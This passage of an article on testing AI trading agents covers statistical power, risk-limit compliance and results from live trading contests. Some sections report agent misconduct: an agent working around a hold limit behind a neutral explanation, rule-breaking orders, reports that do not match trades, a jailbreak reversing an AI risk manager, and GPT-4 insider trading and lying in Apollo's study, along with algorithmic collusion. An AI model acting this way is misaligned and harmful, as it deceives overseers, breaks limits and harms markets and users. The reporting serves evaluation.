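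More runs reduce only the luck that comes from the model's sampling. All of them trade the same days, so their average measures how the model does in that market, not necessarily in the next one. In a pilot for Wang's prompt experiments, for example, three models received four risk rules, such as selling any stock that falls 8% below its purchase price. Their returns rose by 7.3 points on average, and the rules helped in eight of nine pairs of runs. If the pairs were independent, a split that lopsided would occur by chance 4% of the time.

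In a second study, the same four rules lowered Luna's return by 7.5 points on average, with a 95% interval from −23.1 to +6.2. Using only one model may explain part of the reversal. But both studies covered the same three periods, and the rules' effect depended a lot on the market. In the second study, they raised the return by 12.6 points in the bear market of 2022 and lowered it by 25.5 points in 2020. The pilot's nine pairs were therefore closer to three observations, and running more copies over the same periods wouldn't have changed that.

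### Designs that need less data

The cheapest improvement is to compare agents on the same days, so that most of the market's movement cancels out. If two agents both have volatility σ and their returns have correlation ρ, the difference between them has a volatility of

σ × √(2(1 − ρ))

Suppose both agents have a volatility of 20% a year, and one is truly better by 5 percentage points a year. If they trade in different periods, each would need about 250 years for 80% power. If they trade on the same days and their returns have a correlation of 0.9, they need 25 years. Two versions of one agent might have a correlation of 0.98, which reduces the time to 5 years. That is still long, but developers can often backtest over five years.

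Testers can also measure behavior instead of profit. With six pairs of runs, Wang could show that the 30% cash rule lowered the share of Luna's portfolio held in stocks, but not whether the rule raised or lowered returns (95% interval −19.4 to +4.5 points).

Making many small, independent decisions also helps tell skill from luck. If the results of single decisions have a standard deviation of *s* and an average edge of *e*, a tester needs (2.8 × *s* / *e*)² decisions. With a standard deviation of 4% and an edge of 0.1%, that is about 12,500. Gencay notes that a firm making thousands of trades a day can collect enough evidence in months, while a long-term investor needs decades.

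However, the decisions have to be independent. Many of Wang's 9,101 purchases and sales fell on the same days, when stocks tend to move together, so they amount to fewer than 9,101 independent decisions. The 95% interval for their average five-day result was −0.30% to 0.09%, so the standard error was about 0.1 percentage points. The study had 80% power only for an edge of at least about 0.28% per decision, which would be a very good result for a stock held for a week.

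Scored probabilities remove the luck that comes from the size and timing of bets. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculated how many forecasts Foresight Arena, their forecasting contest, would need to show that an agent beats the market price. Their formula allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and requires 80% power:

*n* = 6.18 × 4*q*(1 − *q*) × (*b* − *p*)² / edge²

Here *q* is the chance of the event, *b* is the market's forecast and *p* is the agent's. The edge is the agent's average improvement on the market's Brier score. With *q* at 50% and the two forecasts 15 points apart, detecting an edge of 0.02 takes 348 forecasts, and detecting an edge of 0.01 takes 1,392.

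Edges over a busy market may be smaller still. In Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's simulation, the agents' scores differed from the market's by between 0.003 and 0.008 in most cases. Detecting differences that small would take 2,200 to 15,500 forecasts. At 200 rounds a year with seven questions each, collecting that many would take between a year and a half and 11 years. Three of the simulated agents had real information that the market lacked, yet none had a significant edge after 350 forecasts.

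The higher numbers are for an agent that disagrees with the market by 15 points and gains almost nothing from it, which means most of its disagreement is noise. By the same formula, an agent whose probabilities are exactly right would need far fewer forecasts, about 2,470 if it differed from the market by 5 points each time and about 275 if it differed by 15.

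## Judging risk control and conduct

A few weeks of trading can show whether an agent stays within its limits, though even a year usually can't show whether it has an edge. Each decision subject to a limit is one observation, and whether the agent complied doesn't depend on what the market does next.

In spring 2026, *LiveMACE* ran five models for about 30 days of paper trading, with a decision every four hours and a written list of hard rules. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 earned nearly the same return (5.74% and 5.77%), but DeepSeek passed the hard-rule check 87.7% of the time and GPT only 68.2%.

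If each of the roughly 180 decisions counts as one check, the standard error of that gap is

√(0.877 × 0.123 / 180 + 0.682 × 0.318 / 180) = 0.042

If the decisions were independent, the gap of 19.5 points would be 4.6 standard errors wide. They aren't, because an oversized position stays oversized until the agent sells some of it. With only one independent check a day, the gap would be 1.9 standard errors, which is just short of significance but still a lot to learn in a month. The ranking by rule-keeping was also steadier than the ranking by return, with pairs of models swapping places 8 times during the test compared with 19.

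Rarer breaches take more testing to rule out. If an agent has *n* independent chances to break a rule and never does, its true breach rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). After 100 chances without a breach, that upper limit is about 3%. Only decisions that test the rule count towards *n*. An agent that holds the same position 443 times in a row hasn't shown 443 times that it respects a limit on new orders.

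### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Limit breaches | Orders that would break a limit, as a share of all orders, counted before any filter blocks them | An agent that rarely trades has few chances to break a limit |
| Exit plans kept | Positions closed at the planned price or signal, as a share of all closed positions | The harness may have closed them, not the model |
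| Position growth after losses | Average position after a loss divided by average position after a gain, both as a share of the account | The agent may add risk in other ways, such as a more distant stop |
| Reasons that match actions | Trades whose explanation agrees with the order, the data and the account, as a share of all trades | The model may have made up the explanation after choosing |
| Behavior under faults | Planted faults that the agent handles safely, as a share of all planted faults | A safe default in the harness can hide the model's mistake |

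Tracking the size of an agent's positions can reveal risks that don't show up in its returns. Suppose an agent bets $100 at even odds and doubles the bet after each loss, ending the round when it wins or has lost five times in a row. On average, it gains $100 in 31 of 32 rounds and loses $3,100 in the other, so its expected profit is zero. Over 20 rounds, it has a 53% chance of having no losing rounds, but the doubling is visible as soon as it loses a bet.

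Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026), in *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, report several of these measures for four agents run by their company, Hygentra, which sells a trading platform with such controls. The agents closed 2,627 positions between February and August 2026, mostly in simulation, and 97.5% of their gross losses fell within the stops they had declared in advance. The risk they declared also stayed stable after losses. Even with this discipline, the busiest agent lost an average of 0.043% per trade.

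Hygentra's software is mostly responsible for keeping to the stops. The model chooses the asset, direction, stop and target, but a separate engine opens and closes the position. From August 13 to 25, a configuration flag switched off the engine's stops and profit targets.

Testers can deliberately cause an outage like this in a paper account to see whether the model detects that the price has passed its stop. Other useful faults to introduce are an outdated price, a missing account balance and a duplicate order confirmation. Testers should also check what the harness does when the model fails. Leaving the portfolio unchanged, as Wang's harness did, is reasonable for stocks held without leverage but could be ruinous for a leveraged position close to liquidation.

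### Rules that agents kept, broke and got around

Wang's test gives the best evidence that an agent can follow an instruction about risk. When the prompt told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30% of its money in cash whenever the market was uncertain or risk-off, it held 30.3 percentage points less of its portfolio in stocks (95% interval 24.6 to 36.2). The test used six pairs of runs across three market periods, and the agent could choose from nine large stocks and index funds. The share in stocks fell in all six pairs, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time if the rule had no effect. The maximum drawdown shrank by 9.4 points.

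The agent also cut its stock holdings further when the rule required more cash. The share in stocks fell by 36.7 percentage points when the prompt required 30% cash at all times, and by 49.6 points when it required 50%.

The rule was easy to follow because the prompt stated whether the market was uncertain or risk-off, so the model didn't have to judge when the rule applied. An average also can't show that the agent held 30% cash on every such day, so testers should count the days on which it did.

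In one of Nof1's trial runs, an agent got around a rule without technically breaking it. The harness allowed the test model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, at most three "hold" decisions in a row. The model could also record a new trading plan, and it had to give a one-line explanation of its thinking. After three holds, its internal reasoning included a complaint that it couldn't hold again. The model then recorded a new plan with a neutral explanation and went back to holding.

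Nof1 describes one episode during development and doesn't say how often this happened. The rule was also strange, since holding is often the best decision when every trade costs money. The mismatch between the explanation and the internal reasoning is more worrying than the extra holds, because a supervisor who read only the explanation would have seen nothing wrong. Nof1 could have closed the loophole by resetting the count only when the agent traded.

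Newer models also place orders that break clearly stated rules. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave models $100,000 in a simulated market for ten days. The prompt listed rules that varied between settings, such as a ban on selling shares bought the same day or a limit on how far the price may be from the previous close. To test the price limits, the simulation added a 15% price jump on day four and a 15% drop on day seven. The harness blocked every order that broke a rule, so the results count attempted violations.

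| | Orders that broke a market rule | Sessions without any order | Rule-breaking orders, counting only sessions with orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.0% | 42.5% | about 14% |
| Claude Fable | 11.5% | 10.7% | about 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 11.8% | 17.2% | about 14% |

The three models are practically tied in the last column, which divides each rate in the first column by the share of sessions that had orders. Astra seems to have the best record in the first column because that column counts sessions without orders as sessions without breaches.

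Some prompts left out facts the model needed, such as how many shares it had bought that day. These omissions probably explain few of the blocked orders, because the harness blocked a similar proportion when the prompt included the full account. The prompt's framing may matter more. The harness blocked 14.6% of Astra's orders when the prompt gave it an aggressive personality, compared with 3.2% for a conservative one. The two groups traded on different price paths, so personality may not explain the whole difference. Still, testers should try the most aggressive settings that users will be able to choose.

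Some breaches are arithmetic errors. In LiveMACE, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-Max often broke the limit on how much of the account could be in one asset, even after considering it. Suppose the limit is 30%, and an agent has $2,500 of a $10,000 account in Nvidia. It calculates that buying another $400 would bring the share to 29%. But if Nvidia has risen by 8% in the meantime, the holding is worth $2,700 and the account $10,200, so the purchase brings the share to 30.4%. A harness can prevent this by calculating the largest permitted order and including it in the prompt.

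### Whether the stated reasons match the trades

An agent can cite a rule and break it in the same reply. In one ReguSim session, a stock had risen 15.4% in a market with a 10% daily limit. The agent, based on the older DeepSeek V4 Pro, mentioned both numbers, said its order complied with all the rules, and tried to sell 900 shares at the forbidden price.

*AStockArena* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) checked for such mismatches systematically. Thirteen models traded ten Shanghai stocks with simulated money from March through June 2026. For each decision, the study compared the agent's report with its orders, the information available to it, and the change in its account.

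Of the 1,070 reviewed decision points with trades, 73% had at least one problem. The rate ranged from 52% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best return, 10.8%, and problems at 68% of its decision points. GPT-5.1 never traded, so it has no rate.

Most of the problems behind the 73% concerned evidence, so the figure is less serious than it sounds. For example, an agent failed if it cited a company's growing revenue and ignored large losses in the same document, which human analysts also do. Errors about the account are more dangerous, since an agent that is wrong about its positions can break a limit by accident. Haiku misstated its positions, costs, profits or available cash at 49% of its points. At a quarter of Qwen3 235B's points, the trades it described didn't match the change in its account.

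Liu and colleagues also recalculated the returns without the flagged trades. Removing the trades with evidence problems raised the average return by 8.9 percentage points. This suggests that careless reasoning costs money, but removing trades also changes how much stock an account holds. Removing the same number of trades at random would show how much of the gain comes from the change in holdings.

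Language models can do much of this checking. Given a few examples, GPT-6 Pro matched the human reviewers' final labels 94% of the time. But a persuasive explanation can mislead a model that checks another model's orders. In ReguSim, Claude Fable approved more rule-breaking orders when it could read the trader's reasons. Instructing it to explicitly check each rule reduced the error. A checking model should therefore judge the order and the account before it sees the explanation.

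Ordinary code should enforce the risk limits. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a test in which attackers used a jailbreak, text designed to override a model's instructions, on an AI risk manager. On days when an attack was possible, the jailbreak reversed the risk manager's decision at least 95% of the time.

### Insider trading in a simulation

The best-known test of illegal trading dates from 2023, when Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, had GPT-4 play an investment manager at a fictional firm. The simulation had four steps:

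1. The model learns that the firm is under pressure to perform better.
2. It receives a tip based on inside information, and knows that management would disapprove of trading on it.
3. It decides whether to trade.
4. It reports the trade to its manager, who then asks whether it had inside information.

GPT-4 traded on the insider tip more often than not. When questioned, it stuck to a false explanation more than 80% of the time, according to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024). The strongest instruction against illegal trading reduced the rate of insider trades to just above zero.

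*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that the experiment shows only that a model can play a deceptive character consistently, not that it has a deceptive goal of its own. It also notes that the instructions strongly affected how often the model traded on the tip. This is a fair objection to claims about the model's intentions, but it matters less to a firm that wants to use the agent, because an insider trade is illegal whether or not the model was playing a role.

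Researchers still use the scenario. *When Agents Collude* (2026) places its agents at a fictional trading firm and counts an insider trade only if the agent commits to it, not if it reasons toward the trade and then declines. This is a good rule for any conduct test because it separates considering misconduct from committing it.

GPT-4's rates are weak evidence about current models. ReguSim offers some newer evidence, although it didn't involve inside information. Compared with a neutral prompt, asking the agents to make a profit while avoiding detection had no consistent effect on how many orders the harness blocked, but asking them to maximize profit was associated with more blocked orders for Astra, Fable and Kimi. Testers should therefore include ordinary pressure to perform as well as prompts that hint at wrongdoing.

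### Collusion without an agreement

When several traders know a stock is underpriced, they earn more as a group if they buy slowly, because heavy buying pushes up the price. Competition normally prevents this, since each trader gains by buying faster than the rest. In simulations by the economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, trading algorithms that learned by trial and error held back anyway. They earned more than they would have under competition, although nobody had programmed them to cooperate and they couldn't communicate.

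*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes two ways trading algorithms can all end up trading timidly. They can learn that trading aggressively today leads the others to retaliate later, which works only if prices aren't too efficient and the informed traders' advantage isn't too large. They can also share a learning error, where each algorithm gives up on aggressive trades too early because some lost money through bad luck. This error can occur even in efficient markets. Either way, prices reflect less information and other investors find it harder to trade.

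Collusion is probably harder in real markets than in these simulations. A busy exchange has thousands of traders who come and go, while simulated algorithms usually learn against the same few opponents for a very long time. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) studied algorithms that set prices for goods. They paired the algorithms with partners from other training runs and found that cooperation was specific to the pair that had learned together. Most studies of collusion in pricing also simulate only two firms, and *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that collusion is harder to sustain with more.

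Most language-model agents don't learn by trial and error from one trade to the next, so they are unlikely to develop retaliation in this way. But many of them run on the same few models and may make the same mistakes at the same time. Communication also makes collusion easier. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* describes simulated auctions in which agents selling goods colluded more when they could message each other.

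Unusual prices in a simulation don't prove collusion. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that simulated markets of language-model traders were worse at reaching the competitive price than markets of people. Testers can look for collusion by having an agent trade against copies of itself and then against other models. If it trades less aggressively and earns more only against its copies, they should investigate why.

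### What firms must do before they use an algorithm

Financial regulators required tests of trading algorithms long before language models could trade. EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which took effect in January 2018, requires investment firms to test trading algorithms before deploying or substantially updating them. Firms must check that an algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it still works when markets are under stress. They run these tests in an environment separate from live trading.

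The firm must then introduce the algorithm cautiously, with preset limits including the number of assets, the size and number of orders, and the positions it can hold. The firm also needs a kill function that can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders. Once a year, it must test whether its systems can handle twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months.

These duties suit AI agents well, but a firm has to decide what counts as a substantial update, which for a conventional algorithm usually means new code. An agent's behavior can change when someone moves one sentence in the prompt or the provider replaces the model, so firms should repeat at least their conduct tests after either change.

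The US market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2010, requires brokers that give customers access to an exchange to automatically block orders above preset credit or capital limits. They must also block orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones. The duplicate check would help with an agent that keeps resending an order because its account hasn't updated. The rule doesn't require brokers to judge whether a customer's strategy makes sense, so an agent can lose all its money in small, valid orders while its broker complies fully. Someone who connects an agent directly to Hyperliquid has no broker in between, and needs to build such controls into the harness.

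Professional traders don't expect agents to replace them soon. They cite the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships, according to *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), a November article in the trade publication Risk.net. Traders have an obvious interest in this conclusion, but their concern about rogue agents is reasonable because more than one in ten orders from leading models would break stated rules, although ordinary code can block most of those orders before they reach the market.

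## What live tests have found

Most AI agents lost money in the live tests of 2025 and 2026. Many of the tests lasted only a few weeks and didn't compare the agents with a passive portfolio, so they show more about how the agents traded than about which model trades best.

### Alpha Arena's first season

In its first contest, from October 18 to November 3, 2025, Nof1 gave each model $10,000 of real money to trade. In the published results, only Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.1 made a profit, but the figures for the other four models differ between sources. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists balances that Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, shared. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a review of both seasons, gives percentage returns, which the table converts to dollars.

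| Final balance | Azhang's figures, from ForkLog | From Sina's returns |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,231 | $12,232 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | $6,919 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | $4,329 |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | $5,470 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | $3,734 |

Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*, which cites the organizers, reports that GPT-5 lost more than 62%, and Sina's figure is consistent with that. The two lists' balances for Gemini and Grok would nearly match if one list had swapped the two names. Whichever list is right, the six accounts together lost between 28% and 30% of their $60,000.

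Qwen overtook DeepSeek late in the contest and won. After nine days DeepSeek led with $22,031 to Qwen's $18,014, according to ForkLog's *DeepSeek Surpasses GPT-5 in Cryptocurrency Trading Competition*. DeepSeek then lost 52% of its balance in about a week, while Qwen lost 32%.

Qwen's final gain of 22% could easily be luck. If an account's volatility is 100% a year, its typical random gain or loss over 17 days is about 22%, and an account that can halve in a week is probably more volatile than that. Nof1 didn't publish a buy-and-hold result for the six coins, so it isn't clear how much of the group's loss came from the falling market.

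Azhang said Nof1 deliberately made the task hard by giving the agents only long series of numbers, which language models handle poorly. The season is therefore a fair test of models trading on price data alone, but not of agents that can read the news.

### Season 1.5

From November 20 to early December 2025, Nof1 ran a second contest, in which AI models traded perpetual futures on six US technology stocks and the Nasdaq 100 index. The student paper *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments* names the eight models: Grok 4.20, Grok 4, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Max.

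Each model traded four separate accounts of $10,000, one under each set of rules:

- **New Baseline:** no extra restrictions
- **Monk Mode:** a defensive style with strict stops
- **Situational Awareness:** the model could see its rivals' balances and ranks
- **Max Leverage:** high leverage

Only six of the 32 accounts made money, and as a group the 32 lost about a third of their $320,000, according to a Bloomberg article republished by ThinkAdvisor. The accounts all traded the same few stocks over the same two weeks, so their results were far from independent.

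Grok 4.20 had the best result, a gain of 34.6% in Situational Awareness, where it could see its rivals. Across its four accounts it gained 12.1%, so the other three must have averaged about 4.6%. The 34.6% gain is weak evidence that seeing its rivals helped Grok, because it comes from a single account that was picked out afterwards as the best of 32.

Grok made 158 trades in that account, while Qwen made 1,418 under the same prompt. At the platform's current standard fee of 0.09%, 1,418 orders of $1,000 each would cost $1,276, about an eighth of the account, and 158 would cost $142. Some contracts have much lower fees, so this is only a rough guide to what Qwen paid.

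While Season 1 was running, Nof1 wrote that it was close to finalizing Season 2. More than a year later, on November 27, 2026, Sina reported that Season 2 hadn't begun. Nof1 plans to test models it develops itself, with web search, longer reasoning and several steps per decision. It also intends to run longer contests and to add buy-and-hold and momentum portfolios for comparison, which would fix two of the biggest weaknesses so far.

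Nof1 now has more at stake in the results, having raised $15 million in May 2026. Of that, $3 million came from SUI Group, a listed company that holds cryptocurrency and hopes to use Nof1's models to earn a return on it. In its announcement, SUI Group described the two seasons as validating Nof1's thesis that today's models need purpose-built training and infrastructure to trade well. General models did lose money in these contests, but no purpose-built model took part, so the results provide no evidence that one would do better.

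### Stocks and prediction markets with simulated money

The same kind of model can look competent or reckless depending on the market. In LiveTradeBench, Yu and colleagues at the University of Illinois had 21 models each manage two simulated portfolios from August 18 to October 24, 2025. One held 15 large US stocks and cash, and the other held contracts on ten Polymarket questions, such as whether the US would enter a recession in 2025.

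All 21 models made money in stocks, with a median return of 3.6%. They couldn't use leverage or sell short, so in a rising market only quite bad choices would have lost money. On Polymarket, 17 of the 21 lost money and the median return was −22.4%. Trading costs can't explain those losses, because the simulator charged none.

The two rankings had little in common. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had the best Polymarket return, 20.5%, but came tenth in stocks. OpenAI's o3 came second in stocks with 6.0% and lost 54.8% on Polymarket. Across all 21 models, the rank correlation between the two sets of returns was 0.17. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6, so a moderate link remains possible.

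Yu and colleagues also checked whether the agents were just guessing by recalculating the returns as if each agent had held its portfolio from several days earlier. If the agents' newer decisions have value, the older portfolios should do worse. The delay lowered returns by about 2 percentage points on Polymarket, but a two-day delay in stocks raised them by 0.03 points. Yu and colleagues conclude that the agents don't act randomly, which is probably true, but the test also suggests that the agents' latest decisions added very little in stocks.

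Only one of nine models made money in DeepFund, which took place while stocks were falling. The direction of the stock market is a simpler explanation for the difference between this result and LiveTradeBench's than improvement in the models between the two tests.

In *AI-Trader*, six models traded the stocks of the Nasdaq 100, 50 large companies listed in Shanghai, and ten cryptocurrencies. The agents started with only prices, their holdings and a set of tools, and had to find any other information themselves. Most had poor returns and weak risk management. They beat the market more easily in the US than in Shanghai. Fan and colleagues, who built the benchmark, attribute this to the higher liquidity of US stocks and the influence of government policy on Chinese ones. That is plausible, but the markets differ in many other ways, including how much English-language news and analysis the models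 have read about them.

*Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another arena, which opened on November 19, 2025. Its agents traded US stocks and funds every hour with $10,000 of simulated money. Models that could explain financial concepts well often failed to trade profitably.

### Foreign exchange

After six weeks of the University of Hong Kong's Agentic Trader, the ten models' returns ranged from 9.9% for Qwen3.5 Plus to −15.1% for DeepSeek V3.2. Kimi K2.5 and ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite were also among the most profitable. GLM and GPT-5.4 roughly broke even, while Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax lost substantial amounts.

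HKU Business School's announcement is inconsistent about which model won. It twice names Qwen as the most profitable, once with a return of 9.9%, but later names Kimi as the model with the strongest return. Qwen is the safer reading because the announcement gives a figure only for its return. It is unclear whether the models traded real money.

The three most profitable models each made between 500 and 800 trades, while DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made more than 1,000. Grok 4.1 Fast made only about 200 but wasn't among the top three, so fewer trades didn't always mean more profit.

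### Thousands of accounts on one model

In DXRG's real-money contest, agents running on the same Qwen model traded for all 3,505 accounts. From February 26 to March 18, 2026, they traded 12 memecoins, which are cryptocurrencies that start as jokes and have little use beyond speculation.

Barton and colleagues report that the median account ended with about 49% of its starting value, although users together withdrew 92% of the ether they had deposited. Both figures can be true if larger accounts did much better than small ones, or if users withdrew some of their money before the agents traded it.

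The contest's 2.3% fee per trade could by itself explain a median loss of that size. An account that trades its full value 30 times loses about half of it to fees, since 0.977³⁰ is about 0.5. The agents made roughly 300,000 transactions, or about 87 per active account, though many used only part of the account.

DXRG also compared its second, mostly simulated fleet with human retail traders on Hyperliquid. The table shows the results up to August 15, 2026.

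| | DXRG's agents | Retail traders |
|---|---|---|
| Completed trades that made money (four days) | 41% | 50% |
| Median return per completed trade (four days) | −0.094% | +0.002% |
| Active accounts that made money (one week) | 15% | 53% |
| New positions that bet on a rise | about 78% | about 60% |

The comparison probably overstates how well human traders do, because DXRG took its sample from Hyperliquid's leaderboard and included only accounts with $1,000 to $100,000, which leaves out traders who had already lost nearly everything. It also covered only four days, and a small fall in prices would hurt agents that mostly bet on rises. But DXRG has no obvious reason to make its own agents look bad, and its simulator favored them by charging no slippage, so the finding that they had no advantage over ordinary traders is credible.

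### The results side by side

The table includes two tests from earlier sections, Prediction Arena and *LiveMACE*.

| Money | Test | Market | Length | Finished ahead | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Alpha Arena Season 1 | Crypto perpetuals | 17 days | 2 of 6 models | +22% to about −60% |
| Real | Alpha Arena Season 1.5 | Stock perpetuals | 2 weeks | 6 of 32 accounts | Best +35%; all accounts together about −33% |
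| Real | Prediction Arena | Kalshi | 57 days | 0 of 6 models | −16% to −31% |
| Real | DXRG's contest | Memecoins | 21 days | 16% of 3,505 accounts | Median about −51% |
| Simulated | LiveTradeBench | US stocks | 50 trading days | 21 of 21 models | +1.8% to +6.3% |
| Simulated | LiveTradeBench | Polymarket | 50 trading days | 4 of 21 models | −58% to +21% |
| Simulated | DeepFund | US stocks | 24 trading days | 1 of 9 models | Mostly losses, while the S&P 500 fell 6.9% |
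| Simulated | LiveMACE | Crypto and US stocks | About 30 days | At least 2 of 5 models | DeepSeek +5.8%, GPT-5.4 +5.7% |
| Unclear | Agentic Trader | Mainly currencies | 6 weeks | At least 3 of 10 models | −15.1% to +9.9% |

Agents appear to have done much worse in tests with real money than in those with simulated money, but probably not mainly because the money was real. Both Alpha Arena seasons allowed high leverage, and DXRG's contest had an extreme fee. The simulated Polymarket accounts had neither and also lost heavily.

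Jim Moran, who writes the finance blog Flat Circle, counted results across 11 arenas, according to ThinkAdvisor. Every arena had at least one model that made money, but the median model made money in only two.

At least one model making a profit in an arena is weak evidence of skill. If six models without any skill each have an even chance of making a profit, at least one of them will do so 98% of the time. The median model's results are more informative. If it also had an even chance in each arena, it would make money in two or fewer of 11 only about 3% of the time. That calculation assumes that the arenas are independent, but they aren't, since a bad month for crypto can cause losses in several at once. Still, trading costs push the typical agent's return below zero, so agents without an edge would be expected to lose money in most arenas.

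### Habits that recur

In three live contests, agents that traded more often tended to do worse. In Alpha Arena's first season, Gemini 2.5 Pro made 238 trades and lost about half its money or more, while Qwen made 43 and won. In Season 1.5, the most successful account traded about a ninth as often as Qwen's did under the same prompt. In Agentic Trader, two of the three busiest models had substantial losses. Trading fees certainly explain part of this link, but losses could also lead agents to trade more, and none of the contests assigned trading frequency at random.

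How often a model trades also depends on the setup. Qwen3-Max made 43 trades in 17 days under one setup and 1,418 in two weeks under another, about 40 times as many per day. The Grok models were more consistent. Grok 4 was usually the least active model in Nof1's trial runs, Grok 4.20 traded little in its best account, and Grok 4.1 Fast made the fewest trades reported for Agentic Trader.

Some models traded in similar ways from one contest to the next. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely bet on falling prices in Nof1's trial runs or in Season 1. Azhang told Bloomberg that in the next contest Claude again mostly bet on rises, while Gemini readily bet on falls and Qwen readily used high leverage. In the trial runs, Qwen took the largest positions, often several times the size of GPT-5's, and set its exits closest to the purchase price.

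These habits are fairly stable within Nof1's harness, but they don't always carry over to another one. Nof1 found that GPT-5 took small positions, while LiveTradeBench describes the same model as risk-seeking because its Polymarket portfolio was very volatile and it rarely held more than 10% in cash. LiveTradeBench also counts Kimi K2 among the risk-seekers, yet its successor K2.5 stood out for careful risk management in Agentic Trader.

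**Following recent prices.** When technology stocks rallied in late August 2025, the 21 agents in LiveTradeBench cut their average cash from 17% to 7.5% of the portfolio within four trading days. On October 10, prices fell sharply and every agent lost money. Most then raised their cash. Buying after rises and selling after falls can be a sensible strategy, but it is risky when many agents do it together. In DXRG's contest, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same memecoin within one hour. All of them ran on the same model, so this is an extreme case.

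Traders usually take smaller positions in assets with larger price swings, but the agents in DXRG's second fleet typically used the same leverage however volatile the asset was. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 of the fleet's positions into six groups by how much the price had moved in the previous day. Prices in the most volatile group had moved 5.7 times as much as in the calmest, but the median leverage was 5 in all six. To take the same risk in the most volatile group as in the calmest, the agents would have had to cut their leverage there to about 0.9.

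The median loss grew from 0.11% in the calmest group to 0.98% in the most volatile, and the share of positions liquidated rose from 0.7% to 4.3%. Most of the agents ran on one Qwen model, so other models may behave differently. A harness could fix the problem by dividing the permitted position size by recent volatility.

**Missing the exit.** Barton and colleagues also found that 43% of positions had a chance to gain at least 3% within 24 hours, but about half of these closed at a loss. This may sound as though the agents picked good trades and then spoiled them. Chance alone would produce a similar number, though. For a price that moves at random, the probability of touching a gain of *a* at some point in a given period is

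2 × (1 − Φ(*a* / σ))

where σ is the volatility over that period and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A typical coin in the sample had an hourly volatility of about 0.8%, or 3.9% over 24 hours, so a randomly chosen position would touch a 3% gain about 44% of the time. The missed gains are therefore weak evidence that the agents can pick trades, although better exit rules could still have reduced their losses.

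### Rankings that don't

DeepSeek V3.2 finished last in Agentic Trader with a loss of 15.1%. It gained 5.8% in LiveMACE, which ran from April 13 to May 13, 2026. The difference could come from the markets, the harnesses, luck or a combination of these, but not from a new version of the model, because the two tests overlapped in time.

GPT-5 came last in Alpha Arena's first season but third of 21 in LiveTradeBench's stock portfolio, even though the two tests overlapped by a week. Grok 4 did badly in the same Alpha Arena season but was one of only four models to make money on Polymarket. The rankings changed from run to run even in Nof1's own trials, where nearly everything else stayed the same.

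Qwen comes closest to an exception. Its models won Season 1 and probably Agentic Trader, and Qwen was the only one of four methods to make money in the real-money stage of the crypto benchmark on OKX. But "Qwen" covers many models, and another, Qwen3-235B Thinking, came last of 21 in both of LiveTradeBench's markets. Luck plays a large part in these contests, so three good results from different versions aren't enough to recommend the family.

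None of the tests in the table included a model released since September 2026, so it is still unclear whether newer models trade better. However, DXRG's replay of saved decisions found no clear improvement from using Claude Fable 5 instead of a much cheaper model.

### What public contests leave out

Agents in public arenas mostly use data anyone can get. Moran expects the same agents to do better inside a good hedge fund, which has proprietary research and gets better prices for its trades. That is plausible, but the fund would have to show that the agent adds something to the research it already has.

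Models may also be more useful for narrower tasks than for running an account. Intelligent Alpha, a firm with its own AI-driven fund, gives ten models financial filings, analyst forecasts and up to ten web searches, and asks them to predict company earnings. ChatGPT got the direction right 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025. That score is hard to judge without knowing how often a simple guess would be right, because large companies beat analysts' forecasts more often than they miss them.

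Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, has followed several AI trading projects. In *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It*, he calls their results so far indistinguishable from random. He also argues that anyone whose agent finds an edge will keep quiet about it, because trading on it pays better than publicity. Public contests are therefore good evidence about the agents that entered them, but much weaker evidence about what trading firms have achieved in private.

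## What trading results say about general AI capability

Nof1 presented Alpha Arena as more than a trading contest. Its website called markets "the ultimate test of intelligence", according to Empire's *AI trades on Hyperliquid*. HKU Business School calls live trading one of the most demanding real-world tests of a language model. In *Financial Markets*, a talk from the trading firm Susquehanna, Nazari (2025) argues that markets combine prediction with action under real risk and expose models that fit past data too closely.

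Nof1 has a commercial interest in this idea. According to ThinkAdvisor, its main business is a system for retail traders who want to build AI agents. But Ross, who saw no skill in Alpha Arena's results, also thinks it would be an important finding if a language model could reliably trade well. He says a trading test might measure a side of intelligence that other benchmarks miss.

### Four arguments for markets

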